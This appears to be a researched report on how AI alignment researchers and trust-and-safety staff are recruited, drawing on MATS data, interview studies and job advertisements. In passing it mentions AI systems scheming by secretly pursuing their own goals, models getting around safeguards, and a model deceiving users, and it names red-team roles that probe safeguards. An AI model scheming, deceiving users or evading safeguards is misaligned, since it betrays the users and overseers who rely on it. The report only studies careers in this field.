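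The next step is a grant, internship or fellowship, which lets someone try the work without giving up an income. Hobbhahn did research on the side with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, then paused his PhD to join MATS, where he developed Apollo's research agenda and found some of its first staff. Nanda did three internships in a year before Anthropic offered him a job. Kaufman did his MATS fellowship at Redwood and stayed. Wu attended an interpretability bootcamp, worked with the Alignment Research Center and eventually joined OpenAI to work on alignment.

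When hiring, an employer may already have known a candidate for years and seen much of their work. This gives the candidate an advantage over an equally able engineer who heard about the vacancy last week.

The Coefficient Giving post uses these stories to argue that grants for student groups and fellowships work. Its author admits to some cherry-picking, and most of the stories begin in 2022 or earlier. But they suggest why contacts might matter more than a list of courses. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* counted how many kinds of AI safety activity each summer 2026 applicant had taken part in. The count barely predicted whether mentors would rank an applicant, with an AUC of 0.525.

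### How many researchers came this way

There seems to be no recent figure for the share of alignment researchers who came through effective altruism or the rationalist community. In the newest relevant survey, from 2023, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people about the four most important influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, 12% named effective altruism conferences, and 11% named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

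These percentages overlap, and the respondents were a broader group than alignment researchers. They worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, and included policy staff, community organisers and people early in their careers. Coefficient Giving found some of them through organisations that recruit people into this work. Respondents may also have been more likely to think of programmes that Coefficient Giving funded, since it was running the survey.

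The survey is also out of date. It mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and the number of technical safety researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. So at least half of today's researchers probably joined after the period it covers.

The share of alignment researchers who came through effective altruism is probably falling. A grant-maker at Coefficient Giving believes that many more people came through the movement before 2023, and that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly.

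What employers look for shows signs of the same change. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026) draws on seven interviews and one written response, mostly from organisations working on governance or on building up the field. It concludes that fellowships linked to effective altruism used to be a recognised credential for operations and management jobs, but have become a less reliable signal. The interviews did not cover research jobs, where the change could be smaller or larger.

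According to *The soul of EA is in trouble*, many people who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. A new survey that asked researchers whether they are effective altruists would therefore miss those who came through the movement and then dropped the label. A better survey would ask how they first heard about the field and who helped them get their first job.

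### A community of shared belief

Critics worry that a close network passes on beliefs as well as job offers. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe the people around AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They examine four of its activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

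Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student interested in the ethics of technology. The student joins a group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, and decides on a career reducing the risks of AI. After taking a job building language models, the student keeps up with safety research through the same forums. A single community has now shaped the student's moral priorities, choice of career and what the student reads about the evidence. As its members spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas gain influence there.

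If this is right, a reference could partly be a judgement about whether someone thinks like the rest of the field. Data from MATS offer some support. Applicants for summer 2026 had to put a set of AI risks in order, and MATS scored how closely each answer matched a reference ordering. Mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth for agreement and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. However, people who have studied AI safety would probably match the reference ordering more closely anyway, so mentors may have been responding to knowledge more than to shared belief.

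*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, which Coefficient Giving mainly funds, reports that researchers, funders and company staff often work in the same few buildings, and that some live together or date each other. It warns that people in such a small circle can mistake groupthink for truth. To join the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, even people who work on alignment professionally need to win "significant trust" from existing members.

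Independent checks could catch mistakes that a close-knit group misses. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that the field needs more of them. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an outside replication, audit or test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations in some detail. One person coded this small sample. The study also had no comparison group from the rest of machine learning, so the lack of outside checks may not be unique to alignment research.

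Ahmed and colleagues set out to explain how the community sustains itself, not to measure how many researchers belong to it or whether its members make poor hiring decisions. The field has grown quickly since their study, and many newcomers may have had little to do with effective altruism. But references come mostly from senior people, who are more likely to have entered the field while the network was small. The community could therefore keep a strong influence on hiring for some time after it stops supplying most recruits.

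### The case for relying on references

The field is close-knit partly for practical reasons. Most academics dismissed alignment as a fringe subject until quite recently, so researchers had to find colleagues and funders elsewhere. Employers also save time by hiring people they know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that choosing someone familiar was "just so much easier" than investigating a stranger from the internet.

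Relying on references makes sense when other evidence is poor, as it was in applications to MATS. Employers interviewed for *AI safety is maturing* found that written applications had become less useful because candidates can produce them with AI. A former supervisor can describe months of a candidate's work, which is harder to fake.

Suppose 2,000 people apply for jobs at several organisations, and 100 of them would be good at the work. A test that passes 80% of the good candidates and 20% of the others lets through 460 people, of whom only 80, or 17%, are good.

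Now suppose that a quarter of the applicants, good and bad alike, have worked with someone the employers trust. These referees recommend 80% of the good candidates they know and 4% of the others. They would recommend 39 people, 20 of whom (51%) are good. An employer with a few vacancies would sensibly start with those 39. But 75 of the 100 good candidates would get no recommendation, because no trusted referee has worked with them. Hiring by recommendation could therefore work well for each employer while the field as a whole misses most of the good candidates.

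The example depends heavily on referees rarely recommending weak candidates. If they recommended 20% of weak candidates, the same share that passes the test, a recommendation would be no more informative than a pass. Nobody seems to have measured how accurate referees in alignment research are, so the case for references rests mainly on employers' experience. The case is still reasonable, but employers could strengthen it by recording referees' predictions and checking them a year later.

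Fellowships partly solve the problem for outsiders by giving them a chance to work with someone employers trust. But many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. People who already have a referee in the field are also more likely to get into MATS, so newcomers may need a connection to get a fellowship.

### Trust-and-safety jobs in the same network

The network now also advertises some trust-and-safety jobs. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* has listed an enforcement analyst job in Anthropic's Safeguards department, covering violence and extremism, with a salary of $285,000 to $330,000 a year. The analyst reviews high-risk content, looks for new kinds of misuse and designs ways to enforce the rules at scale. The board has also listed research jobs at Apollo on model evaluations and on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its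 own goals.

The board lists the analyst job under "AI safety & policy" and describes it as a way to have a direct, high impact on an important cause. Someone who began in a student reading group could therefore find both trust-and-safety and alignment jobs there. There is no public count of people who have found trust-and-safety jobs this way, and contacts from the community may not help applicants much, since Anthropic asks mainly for experience in its similar child-safety post.

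## Work experience as the credential for trust-and-safety staff

Trust and safety has no required degree or licence, so Shulruff and Menking think it arguably isn't a profession yet. Employers look instead for people who have done similar work, and AI companies often want several years of experience.

Experience is useful evidence partly because the work depends heavily on judgement. One investigator told Shulruff and Menking about receiving perhaps six cases in a day and having to decide which posed the biggest danger before looking into any. A candidate who has made such decisions for years can explain them in an interview, and a former manager knows how they turned out.

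Experience also suggests that someone can cope with the material. In its *Abuse Investigator* advertisement, for a job investigating violent and terrorist uses of its products, OpenAI tells applicants that they should already have shown resilience in similarly stressful work. Shulruff's earlier analysis of job postings found that platforms also asked for "tact" and a "calm demeanor", as well as "passion", which are hard to judge from a degree.

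### What AI companies ask for

Anthropic wants its child-safety enforcement analyst to have worked in trust and safety, content moderation or policy enforcement, and to have dealt directly with child-safety cases. The candidate should also have set up and expanded review processes, and be able to use SQL, a language for querying databases, or a similar tool. Anthropic states no minimum years of experience.

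For its Child Safety Enforcement Specialist role, OpenAI asks for experience investigating child abuse or comparable problems and a working knowledge of how to report cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It doesn't require engineering skills.

More senior operational jobs require a minimum number of years of experience. For its *Enforcement Operations Lead*, Anthropic asks for at least five years in trust-and-safety operations, managing moderation programmes or a related field. The lead manages the outside firms that review content for Anthropic, reports enforcement figures to regulators and oversees copyright cases. Candidates must therefore have managed vendors or contractors and checked the quality of their work, which they could probably have done only at a company with a large moderation operation.

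People who write trust-and-safety policy may need a background in another field. Anthropic's job posting *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026) requires deep expertise in weapons systems and experience somewhere like a military research laboratory, a defence agency or a weapons manufacturer. Trust-and-safety experience is the last of five preferred qualifications.

OpenAI's violence investigator role requires the most experience of all, at least 12 years of tracking dangerous people or handling cases that involve them. Candidates may have done this in law enforcement, threat assessment, psychology or licensed social work, among other fields. OpenAI also wants at least two years' experience of helping to automate such work, but doesn't name a degree. Almost no alignment researchers could meet a 12-year requirement in their own field, because it was tiny a decade ago.

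These job advertisements are to some extent wish lists. Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification, and it accepts equivalent experience in place of a bachelor's degree for all three of its posts. The advertisements also don't show whom the companies eventually hired.

Long experience at a social network may no longer be enough. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) requires experience with generative AI products, including writing prompts that help with content review. An analyst at an AI company may also have to read a long exchange between a customer and a model and work out what the customer plans to do with the answers, whereas a moderator at a social network mostly judges posts that other people can see.

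Nobody seems to have checked whether years of experience predict good trust-and-safety work, as MATS did for its fellows' credentials. Companies that grade their reviewers' decisions could do this fairly easily by comparing the accuracy of new analysts from other platforms with that of new analysts from elsewhere, once both groups had received the same training.

### The backgrounds of 47 professionals

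Shulruff and Menking provide some of the best recent evidence on where trust-and-safety staff come from, though their study covers technology companies in general. They conducted 47 interviews in 2023 and 2024 as part of a project on the history of the field. They invited people at in-person events and then used snowball sampling, in which participants suggest others.

This produced an experienced group. Of the 47 interviewees, 34 had spent at least ten years in the field. Thirty-five lived in North America.

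The interviewers didn't ask about education, but 27 people mentioned what they had studied. Eight named political science, six social work or psychology, five computer science, four law, two the humanities and two media or communications. A few also mentioned earlier careers: five had come from civil society, two from policing or national security, and one each from a university and a government job.

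Few of the trust-and-safety staff interviewed were known to have a background in law, policing or intelligence, although some teams began inside legal departments and AI companies now advertise for investigators. Of the 27 people who discussed their studies, only 4 had studied law, fewer than had studied social work or psychology. Thirteen interviewees had been content moderators, while only 2 were known to have been police or intelligence officers.

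But 20 of the 47 interviewees said nothing about their studies, which is enough to change the answer. Lawyers would make up 9% of the 47 (4 people) if none of those 20 had studied law, and 51% (24 people) if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the true share could easily be double the 15% among those who answered. The figure for former police and intelligence officers is even less certain, because so few people mentioned their earlier sectors.

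How Shulruff and Menking found their interviewees could also have affected the results. People who go to industry events may differ from those who don't, and participants tend to suggest people they know. Moderators at outsourcing firms were unlikely to be in the sample. Investigators may also have been harder to reach, since some trust-and-safety staff work under aliases to avoid threats and harassment.

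Most of these people also entered the field by 2014, long before companies sold chatbots such as Claude, so their careers are better evidence of how platforms hired then than of how AI companies hire now. Shulruff and Menking do not claim to describe the whole occupation, and they note that their interviews ended too early to capture the effects of generative AI.

TSPA's *2024 T&S Professionals Global Compensation Report* drew on more than 500 respondents in over 30 countries, and the association closed its second survey in September 2026, according to TSPA's *Global Compensation Survey for T&S Professionals*. A survey with that many respondents would give much firmer figures if it asked everyone about their degree and previous jobs, though people who volunteer for surveys may not be typical either.

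### Routes into the work

*What We Do*, from the professional association TSPA, says that people in the field have no "set trajectory or shared disciplinary approach". Large companies may offer a career path from one trust-and-safety job to the next, but smaller ones often don't. Built In's *How Do You Launch a Career in Trust and Safety?*, which draws on dozens of interviews, similarly describes people who have combined work in policy, engineering and product management. Still, some routes are common enough to describe.

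Many people start in content moderation or customer support. Of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees, 13 had been moderators and 7 had worked in customer support. Some may have done both, but between 16 and 20 people, more than a third of the sample, had done at least one. Several later moved into jobs with more influence. One described going from reviewing individual posts and accounts to writing policy that would apply to hundreds of them.

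Moderators learn things that are useful well beyond moderation. Around 2014, one interviewee's team was removing videos of executions by the Islamic State group, but other users then uploaded copies. The team realised that even a thousand reviewers couldn't keep up, and asked the engineers for a tool that would find every copy of a video at once. Someone who has had this experience will probably consider early on how an AI company's review process could handle ten times as many cases.

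This background can also lead to a job testing AI models. For its *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations* role, Anthropic asks for experience in trust and safety, content operations, policy enforcement or a related role at a technology company. The analyst tests new models before launch, looks for unexpected changes in their behaviour and helps experts design new tests. Alignment researchers, who also test models, usually need to be able to program, but Anthropic asks these analysts only to be eager to learn more technical tools.

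It is less clear how often moderators at outsourcing firms make this move. Only three of the 47 interviewees reported a role at such a firm. AI companies also use outside reviewers, and an analyst who trains them might notice a good one, but there seem to be no figures on how many reviewers the companies later hire.

People with a background in law or policy usually write rules, advise on new products or deal with regulators. Thirteen of the interviewees were working in policy at the time, more than in any other specialism. Other careers can also provide relevant skills. One interviewee compared the work to journalism because both require holding several conflicting points of view in mind.

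Demand for legal knowledge may be growing. Interviewees said regulatory compliance was becoming a bigger part of the job, and Anthropic prefers an operations lead who has handled regulatory reporting. Its weapons-policy manager must understand the laws on weapons and their transfer and write rules that work in several jurisdictions. Neither post requires a law degree, so Anthropic treats legal knowledge as something people can learn in earlier jobs.

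Investigators may come from the police, intelligence agencies or other technology companies, and the experience they need varies a good deal. OpenAI's *Technical Intelligence Analyst* requires three years in technical intelligence, trust and safety, operational risk or a similar field, plus strong SQL and Python. OpenAI wants four times as much experience from its violence investigator, perhaps because the analyst mostly builds tools and studies patterns, while the investigator may have to decide within hours whether someone's life is in danger.

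OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)* describes a job close to alignment research. The team that investigates misuse also studies AI self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. OpenAI asks for at least six years' experience and deep expertise in investigating complex or adversarial systems, ideally in AI safety, security or trust and safety. A former fraud investigator and a former alignment researcher could both be plausible candidates.

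Companies also recruit from civil society, which was the most common earlier sector in the interviews, although only five people mentioned it. Someone who has worked with victims of online abuse may know how abusers behave and what kind of help victims want, which a company would otherwise have to learn from complaints. Some interviewees had also managed or moderated online communities as volunteers. In its careers advice for the field, Harvard (2026) recommends groups such as the Coalition Against Online Violence as well as the professional association.

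Other recruits may have lost jobs at large platforms. Technology companies laid off many trust-and-safety staff in 2022 and 2023, just as AI companies were beginning to serve millions of customers. One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said that layoffs usually left trust and safety "really gutted". The people laid off had the experience that Anthropic and OpenAI now ask for, so an AI company could hire them without training them from scratch.

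Some trust-and-safety staff have probably moved to AI companies, but there seems to be no count of them. All but two of the 47 interviewees were still working in trust and safety or an adjacent job at a technology company. This may not be typical of what happened after layoffs, because people who had left the industry were less likely to attend its events or be suggested by colleagues who took part.

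### Specialists in particular dangers

AI companies increasingly want people who understand one kind of harm in depth. In July 2026, Axios' *Help wanted* counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent dangerous uses of AI, in areas including chemicals and explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime. An Anthropic spokesperson said the job titles name the exact harm because this helps attract the right candidates.

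General moderation experience is poor preparation for some specialist subjects. A customer who asks Claude several questions about handling a radioactive source could be a hospital physicist, a student or someone trying to build a dirty bomb, and many of the same facts would be useful to all three. An analyst who has spent ten years removing hate speech would probably not know which follow-up question should cause concern.

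Companies differ in how they combine subject knowledge with trust-and-safety experience. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026) requires a degree in physics or a nuclear subject, relevant professional experience, or both. It also requires experience in trust and safety, content moderation or policy enforcement on a large platform. Few people are likely to meet both requirements, so Anthropic may have to compromise on one of them.

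Anthropic's 2026 advertisement for a *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* is the clearest exception to the rule that no particular degree is necessary. The company asks for a PhD in chemistry, chemical engineering or a related field, and at least five to eight years in defence against chemical weapons or explosives. But the standard terms at the end set the minimum at a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, so a very strong candidate without a doctorate might still have a chance.

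| Post | Knowledge of the subject | Trust-and-safety or enforcement experience |
|---|---|---|
| Child-safety analyst, Anthropic | Some direct experience required, deep expertise preferred | Required |
| Cyber-harm analyst, Anthropic | Required | Required |
| Nuclear-harms analyst, Anthropic | Related degree or work required | Required |
| Conventional-weapons policy, Anthropic | Required | Preferred |
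| Chemical-weapons policy, Anthropic | PhD and at least 5–8 years | Not mentioned |
| Violence investigator, OpenAI | At least 12 years | Not mentioned |

At Anthropic, the analysts who review accounts need enforcement experience, while the people who write weapons policy can come straight from a laboratory or defence agency. This makes sense because analysts have to get through many cases quickly and consistently, while policy managers have to decide where legitimate research ends and weapons development begins. As a result, some trust-and-safety staff may have no previous experience in trust and safety.

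Similar jobs deal with biological threats. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* is an expert in biological and chemical risks who leads attempts to get around the company's safeguards. Another OpenAI *Abuse Investigator* post, concerned mainly with biological threats, is open only to US citizens who could hold a government security clearance. This rules out many experienced trust-and-safety staff in Dublin, Singapore and elsewhere.

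For child-safety roles, Anthropic prefers candidates who know the scales investigators use to classify abuse images, and tools such as PhotoDNA that recognise copies of known images. People can learn these at a platform, a charity or a reporting centre, so child-safety specialists often have trust-and-safety experience. Judging by the fields OpenAI lists for its investigator role, experts on violent extremism are more likely to come from outside the industry.

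Some specialists could also come through Effective Altruism's job board, which has listed the nuclear-harms post under both AI safety and nuclear security. Effective altruists have long worried about nuclear war, so some of the board's readers may have relevant expertise.

### Former intelligence officers who protect the companies

AI companies also recruit former intelligence officers to protect themselves from spies, which is a different job from trust and safety. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching the company's own staff. In a filing before its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that people had sought jobs there under false identities.

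A person's previous employer is a poor guide to which job they do now. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, but a colleague with the same background could just as well investigate customers who are planning violence.

Corporate security and trust-and-safety work overlap slightly. OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* job is in the security department, but the team pursues both people who try to break into OpenAI's systems and people who misuse its models. News reports about AI companies hiring spies may therefore include a few people who do work close to trust and safety, though most of the jobs Constantin describes are clearly in corporate security.

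### The professional association and university courses

People who want to enter trust and safety now have more help than the field's early staff did. In *Become A Member*, TSPA describes itself as the first organisation devoted to the professional development of trust-and-safety practitioners. It admits current practitioners, students who hope to enter the field, and former practitioners looking for work. It also runs a job board and offers mentoring.

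TSPA volunteers wrote the *Trust & Safety Curriculum*, which includes chapters on the industry and its main roles. Job titles vary a lot between companies, so these chapters can help newcomers who may not realise that "integrity" or "enforcement" jobs are relevant. Shulruff and Menking also mention glossaries and recent investment by universities in related courses.

These resources may help explain why people now enter the field more deliberately. A student can read about the work, meet practitioners and choose a first job with trust and safety in mind. Experienced staff benefit too. Some interviewees described the wider field as an extra team they could share good practice with.

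So far, this training doesn't seem to have become a credential. None of the advertisements in the table mentions TSPA, its curriculum or a university course in trust and safety. An employer learns much less about an applicant from a curriculum they have studied than from a fellowship in alignment research.

Courses may still help people get a first job, but that job will probably be somewhere other than an AI company. Among the posts here that state a number of years of experience, the lowest is three. AI companies therefore depend on social networks, marketplaces, governments and charities to train their future staff. If platforms automate more of the moderation and support work in which many people now start, AI companies could eventually find it harder to hire people with the experience they want, and might have to train more staff themselves.

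## Whether hiring routes shape beliefs about which harms matter

An alignment researcher might worry most about AI systems escaping human control, while a trust-and-safety analyst at the same company worries most about customers who exploit children. A difference like this could arise in three ways:

- Selection: each occupation admits people who already hold different beliefs.
- Socialisation: training and colleagues change people's beliefs after they join.
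- The work itself: daily tasks make some harms vivid and leave others abstract.

More than one of these explanations could be true. But a company that wants its safety staff to consider a wider range of harms needs to know which matters most. Hiring different people would help if selection is the cause, but would do little if the job soon gives everyone the same outlook.

People with very different training may also disagree less about which harms matter than outsiders expect. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and asked them to rate four risks, including human extinction and the gradual loss of human skills. Technical, governance and sociotechnical researchers (the last group studies AI together with the people and institutions that use it) largely agreed on how severe the risks were. The only clear disagreement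 was about timing, with governance researchers expecting the risks sooner. About 71% of the sample worked in academia and the survey had no category for trust-and-safety staff, so disagreement inside AI companies could be greater.

The claim that hiring shapes outlook needs three premises:

1. The hiring routes admit people with different beliefs about harm.
2. Those differences persist once people are in the job.
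3. The tasks alone would not have produced the same differences.

If new recruits lose their old beliefs within a year, hiring can explain only the views of newcomers. And if the tasks would give anyone the same outlook, the recruits' initial disagreements don't affect what they end up believing.

### Whether fellowships select for belief

The clearest evidence of selection comes from MATS's summer 2026 application, which asked applicants to rank risks. The question was meant to help show whether people were working on AI safety "for the right reasons". MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides 2,199 applicants into fifths by this score. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

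| Agreement with the reference ordering | Average score | Seriously considered by a stream | Ranked by a stream | Ranked, as a share of those considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 15.8% | 3.8% | 24% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 18.5% | 5.3% | 29% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 26.1% | 8.4% | 32% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 26.9% | 10.5% | 39% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 30.7% | 15.1% | 49% |

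Across all these applicants, the AUC was 0.646. Either shared belief or knowledge of the field could explain this association. Careful applicants may also write good applications and work out which answer MATS expects, whether or not they believe it. MATS could separate these possibilities by comparing applicants with similar skills and experience who ordered the risks differently, but it doesn't report having done so.

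If the score only measured time spent in the field, applicants' years of involvement in AI safety should predict mentors' choices about as well as the score does. The AUC for years of involvement was 0.597, a little lower than the score's. But only 1,235 applicants gave a usable answer, the difference could be due to chance, and years are a crude measure of knowledge.

MATS concludes that most of the effect arises before mentors choose, because low-scoring applicants often fail to reach the final stage. Among the 791 empirical applicants who reached it, the AUC was 0.612. If MATS is right, the language model's early screening favoured agreement more than the mentors did.

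The figures suggest a more even split. An AUC of 0.5 means no relation, so a fall from 0.646 to 0.612 leaves about three quarters of the original advantage over chance. In the table, applicants in the highest fifth were about twice as likely as those in the lowest to get serious consideration from a stream. Among applicants who got it, those in the highest fifth were again about twice as likely to be on the final list. Much of the effect therefore seems to arise while mentors are choosing, whatever their reasons.

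The overall shift in beliefs was modest. Based on the averages for each fifth, the applicants whom mentors ranked scored about 77, compared with about 69 for the whole pool. A larger shift may happen earlier, when people who aren't worried about advanced AI decide not to apply. Measuring that shift would require asking the same question of people outside the field, such as applicants for trust-and-safety jobs.

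Selection for belief may become stricter. MATS recommends keeping the risk-ranking question as an easy way to screen applicants, and one of its internal memos argues for selecting fellows more strictly for commitment to AI safety. According to *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, strong mission alignment can also help outside candidates get considered for safety research jobs at the leading AI companies. But many of the engineers who build safety techniques into products transfer from elsewhere in the company, and may never have been screened for their beliefs.

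Trust-and-safety employers do not seem to have an equivalent of the MATS question. The requirements in their job advertisements concern experience and resilience, and a candidate could meet them all while holding almost any view about the long-term risks of AI. People may still self-select into the work. One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said she was "just a natural protector" who had defended her friends on the schoolyard. But that is a temperament, and it could lead someone to worry about rogue AI as easily as about online abuse.

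### Mentors' ratings of mission alignment

MATS measures outlook again during the fellowship by asking mentors to rate each fellow's mission alignment, and the ratings tend to be high. In the winter of 2023–24, mentors gave the median fellow 8 out of 10 for what MATS then called "value alignment", and gave 85% of fellows at least 6. A score of 5 described someone who was partly motivated by the mission but might change focus if it became too inconvenient.

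That scale mainly measures commitment, so two fellows could both deserve a 9 even if one expects AI systems to seize power and the other expects people to misuse them.

The mission alignment ratings are also hard to separate from the three other scores that mentors give for a fellow's knowledge and work. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* used principal component analysis, which finds the single score that accounts for the most variation in a set of ratings. If the four ratings were unrelated, that score would account for about 25% of the variation. In four cohorts of 76 to 106 fellows each, it accounted for 60% to 69%, and mission alignment contributed almost as much to it as the other three ratings did.

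MATS calls this a halo effect, in which a mentor who is impressed by a fellow's research also rates the fellow's motives highly. The ratings may also rise together because committed fellows work harder and learn more. Either way, a high rating for mission alignment is weak evidence about what a fellow believes.

In the winter 2023–24 programme, mentors who worked at leading AI companies rated their fellows' alignment at 7.3 on average, compared with 8.0 for other mentors. The company mentors may have been stricter, or they may have attracted fellows who cared more about pay and prestige. If the second explanation is right, the fellows most likely to join AI companies had weaker commitments than fellows in general, and selection would explain less about company staff than the overall MATS figures imply.

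None of this shows whether beliefs persist. Most MATS alumni go on to work in AI safety, but people can stay in a field after changing their minds about why it matters. MATS could easily check by asking alumni to rank the same risks again two years after they applied.

### What trust-and-safety staff want to protect

Evidence about trust-and-safety staff concerns their motives more than their beliefs. Shulruff and Menking interviewed 47 professionals, whose most common motive by far was to protect users and make the world safer, online and offline. The interviewees also enjoyed hard problems, liked their colleagues and valued seeing the results of their work. Fewer mentioned pay or recognition.

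The interviewees also described a shared way of thinking. They tried to hear from both sides of a dispute, notice their own biases, and combine empathy with scepticism. An early manager encouraged one interviewee to see even sexual predators as human beings, and she now tries to separate what people do from who they are.

They often preferred to decide case by case. One interviewee recalled realising that "I'm not going to change the world with policy". Leaving up a post about a woman driving in Saudi Arabia would not win Saudi women the right to drive, but it might get that woman killed. If she asked the company to remove it, the job was to find a way to protect her.

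Shulruff and Menking's finding differs from that of a larger study, *‘Trust and safety’* (Denyer Willis, 2023), which they summarise as showing that staff focused mainly on protecting their companies. The research included 64 interviews with trust-and-safety professionals and observation of a group that brought several companies together. The study compares online platforms to the fortified market towns described by the sociologist Max Weber, where trade depended on someone keeping order inside the walls. On this view, trust-and-safety staff make it safe to do business on a platform, partly by deciding who and what belongs there.

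Both could be right. A company may pay for a fraud team because fraud drives customers away, while its members do the job because they feel sorry for the victims. Asking staff why they do the job will tend to reveal their sympathy for victims, while watching how companies cooperate will tend to reveal the commercial motive. The two goals also often coincide, because a platform full of scams is bad for both users and owners.

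The more favourable account calls for some caution, because people usually describe their own motives generously, and a sample found partly through industry events may include too many who identify strongly with the field. Shulruff and Menking have both worked in or near the field, and they shared a draft with the interviewees. However, some interviewees criticised their employers, and one listed the company itself among the things users need protection from.

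*Trust and Safety*, another interview study, found that staff lacked the visibility, resources and authority to do their jobs meaningfully. Their good intentions may therefore have little effect on what a company does, and a department's decisions may be a poor guide to what its members believe.

Trust-and-safety staff don't seem to have been asked in any of these studies to compare present harms with possible future ones. The interviews don't show whether someone who has spent 15 years removing abuse would dismiss concern about human extinction as a distraction or regard extinction as the ultimate failure to protect users.

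### Experiments, arguments and cases

The two groups may differ more in what convinces them that a harm is real than in which harms they care about. Alignment researchers cannot count the victims of AI systems that do not exist yet, so they have to rely on experiments with today's models and on arguments about how later ones will behave.

Joe Carlsmith's former job at Open Philanthropy is an example of work based mainly on argument. From 2019, he investigated the beliefs behind the organization's grants, including hypotheses that his team summed up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad" (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). One of the team's reports, by Ajeya Cotra, tried to forecast when very powerful AI would arrive, partly by comparing the computing power needed to train it with estimates for the human brain. Readers could check the report's assumptions and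 calculations, but when it appeared, no incident could have confirmed its conclusion.

Trust-and-safety staff work from cases, such as a victim writing in, a reviewer finding an account trading abuse images, or an investigator noticing that 50 accounts belong to one fraudster. With enough cases, the company can count them and look for trends.

These counts also have weaknesses. If a company bans twice as many accounts this year, abuse may have doubled or detection may have improved. It is even harder to measure the effect of a policy, because the harm it prevented leaves no record. In *Evaluating the Forces Shaping the Trust & Safety Industry* (2023), Eissfeldt and Mukherjee, who led trust-and-safety work at the Wikimedia Foundation and Google respectively, describe measurement as one reason policy in the field is so difficult.

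Researchers who study AI disagree about evidence in a similar way. Bo and colleagues asked their 93 participants how useful various methods would be for studying each of the four risks. Sociotechnical researchers rated methods that involved people, such as testing a safety measure with users, 0.74 points higher than methods that did not, such as building an automated benchmark. Technical researchers' preference was 0.32 points smaller.

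But the type of risk mattered just as much as the researcher's field. Preference for methods involving people was 0.33 points smaller for future risks than for current ones, and 0.38 points smaller for low risks than for high ones. Each participant rated all four, so the difference between current and future risks cannot be due to different people answering. Someone who moved from studying current harms to future ones might change their standards of evidence simply because the new subject requires it.

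Follow-up interviews with 17 of the researchers show how colleagues can add to this. Some had mentors who opposed research with human subjects. One was reluctant to do such research because she wanted to be accepted as a theorist and feared colleagues would see it as "woman" research. A doctoral student whose adviser cared mainly about benchmarks planned to "shoehorn in" other topics while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

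In these examples, social pressure changed what people did more clearly than what they believed. The student kept the same interests but hid them. However, a person who publishes only benchmarks for five years may come to trust them more, and an employer reading those publications will see no sign of the earlier doubts.

Cost also affects which methods researchers use. One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a study with human participants that would have cost about $300,000. Another estimated that a typical computational paper costs less than $1,000. Researchers may therefore choose the cheaper method without believing that it produces better evidence. However, only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry, and AI companies have far more money and user data than most universities.

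Whether people work from experiments or from real cases is also an imperfect guide to their occupation. Anthropic's specialists in nuclear and chemical weapons belong to its trust-and-safety department, but they try to prevent AI-assisted attacks of a kind that may never have happened. They have to reason about what a customer could do with an answer, much as alignment researchers reason about what a model could do with more freedom. And an alignment researcher who finds a model deceiving users in ordinary conversations has real cases to examine.

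### The case for the work itself

The work itself, rather than the hiring route, may shape beliefs about which harms matter. People tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily recall examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A child-safety analyst sees new examples of abuse every day, while an alignment researcher may spend the day watching a model get around a safeguard. After two years, each could see the other's problem as less urgent, even if they agreed on everything when they were hired.

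Job responsibilities would strengthen the effect. If an analyst misses a threat, someone may be hurt that night, so the analyst has good reason to think mostly about the present. A researcher on a year-long project to develop methods for future models has good reason to think about where AI is heading. Their priorities would then differ because the company has divided the work between them, even if neither held mistaken or unusual beliefs.

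The interviews with trust-and-safety staff fit this account well. The 47 professionals came from very different backgrounds, yet they described similar motives and a similar habit of looking for the other side of a story. If people who arrive by many routes end up thinking alike, the routes are unlikely to be the main cause of their shared views. One interviewee said that listening to people she disagreed with had changed how she approached such discussions.

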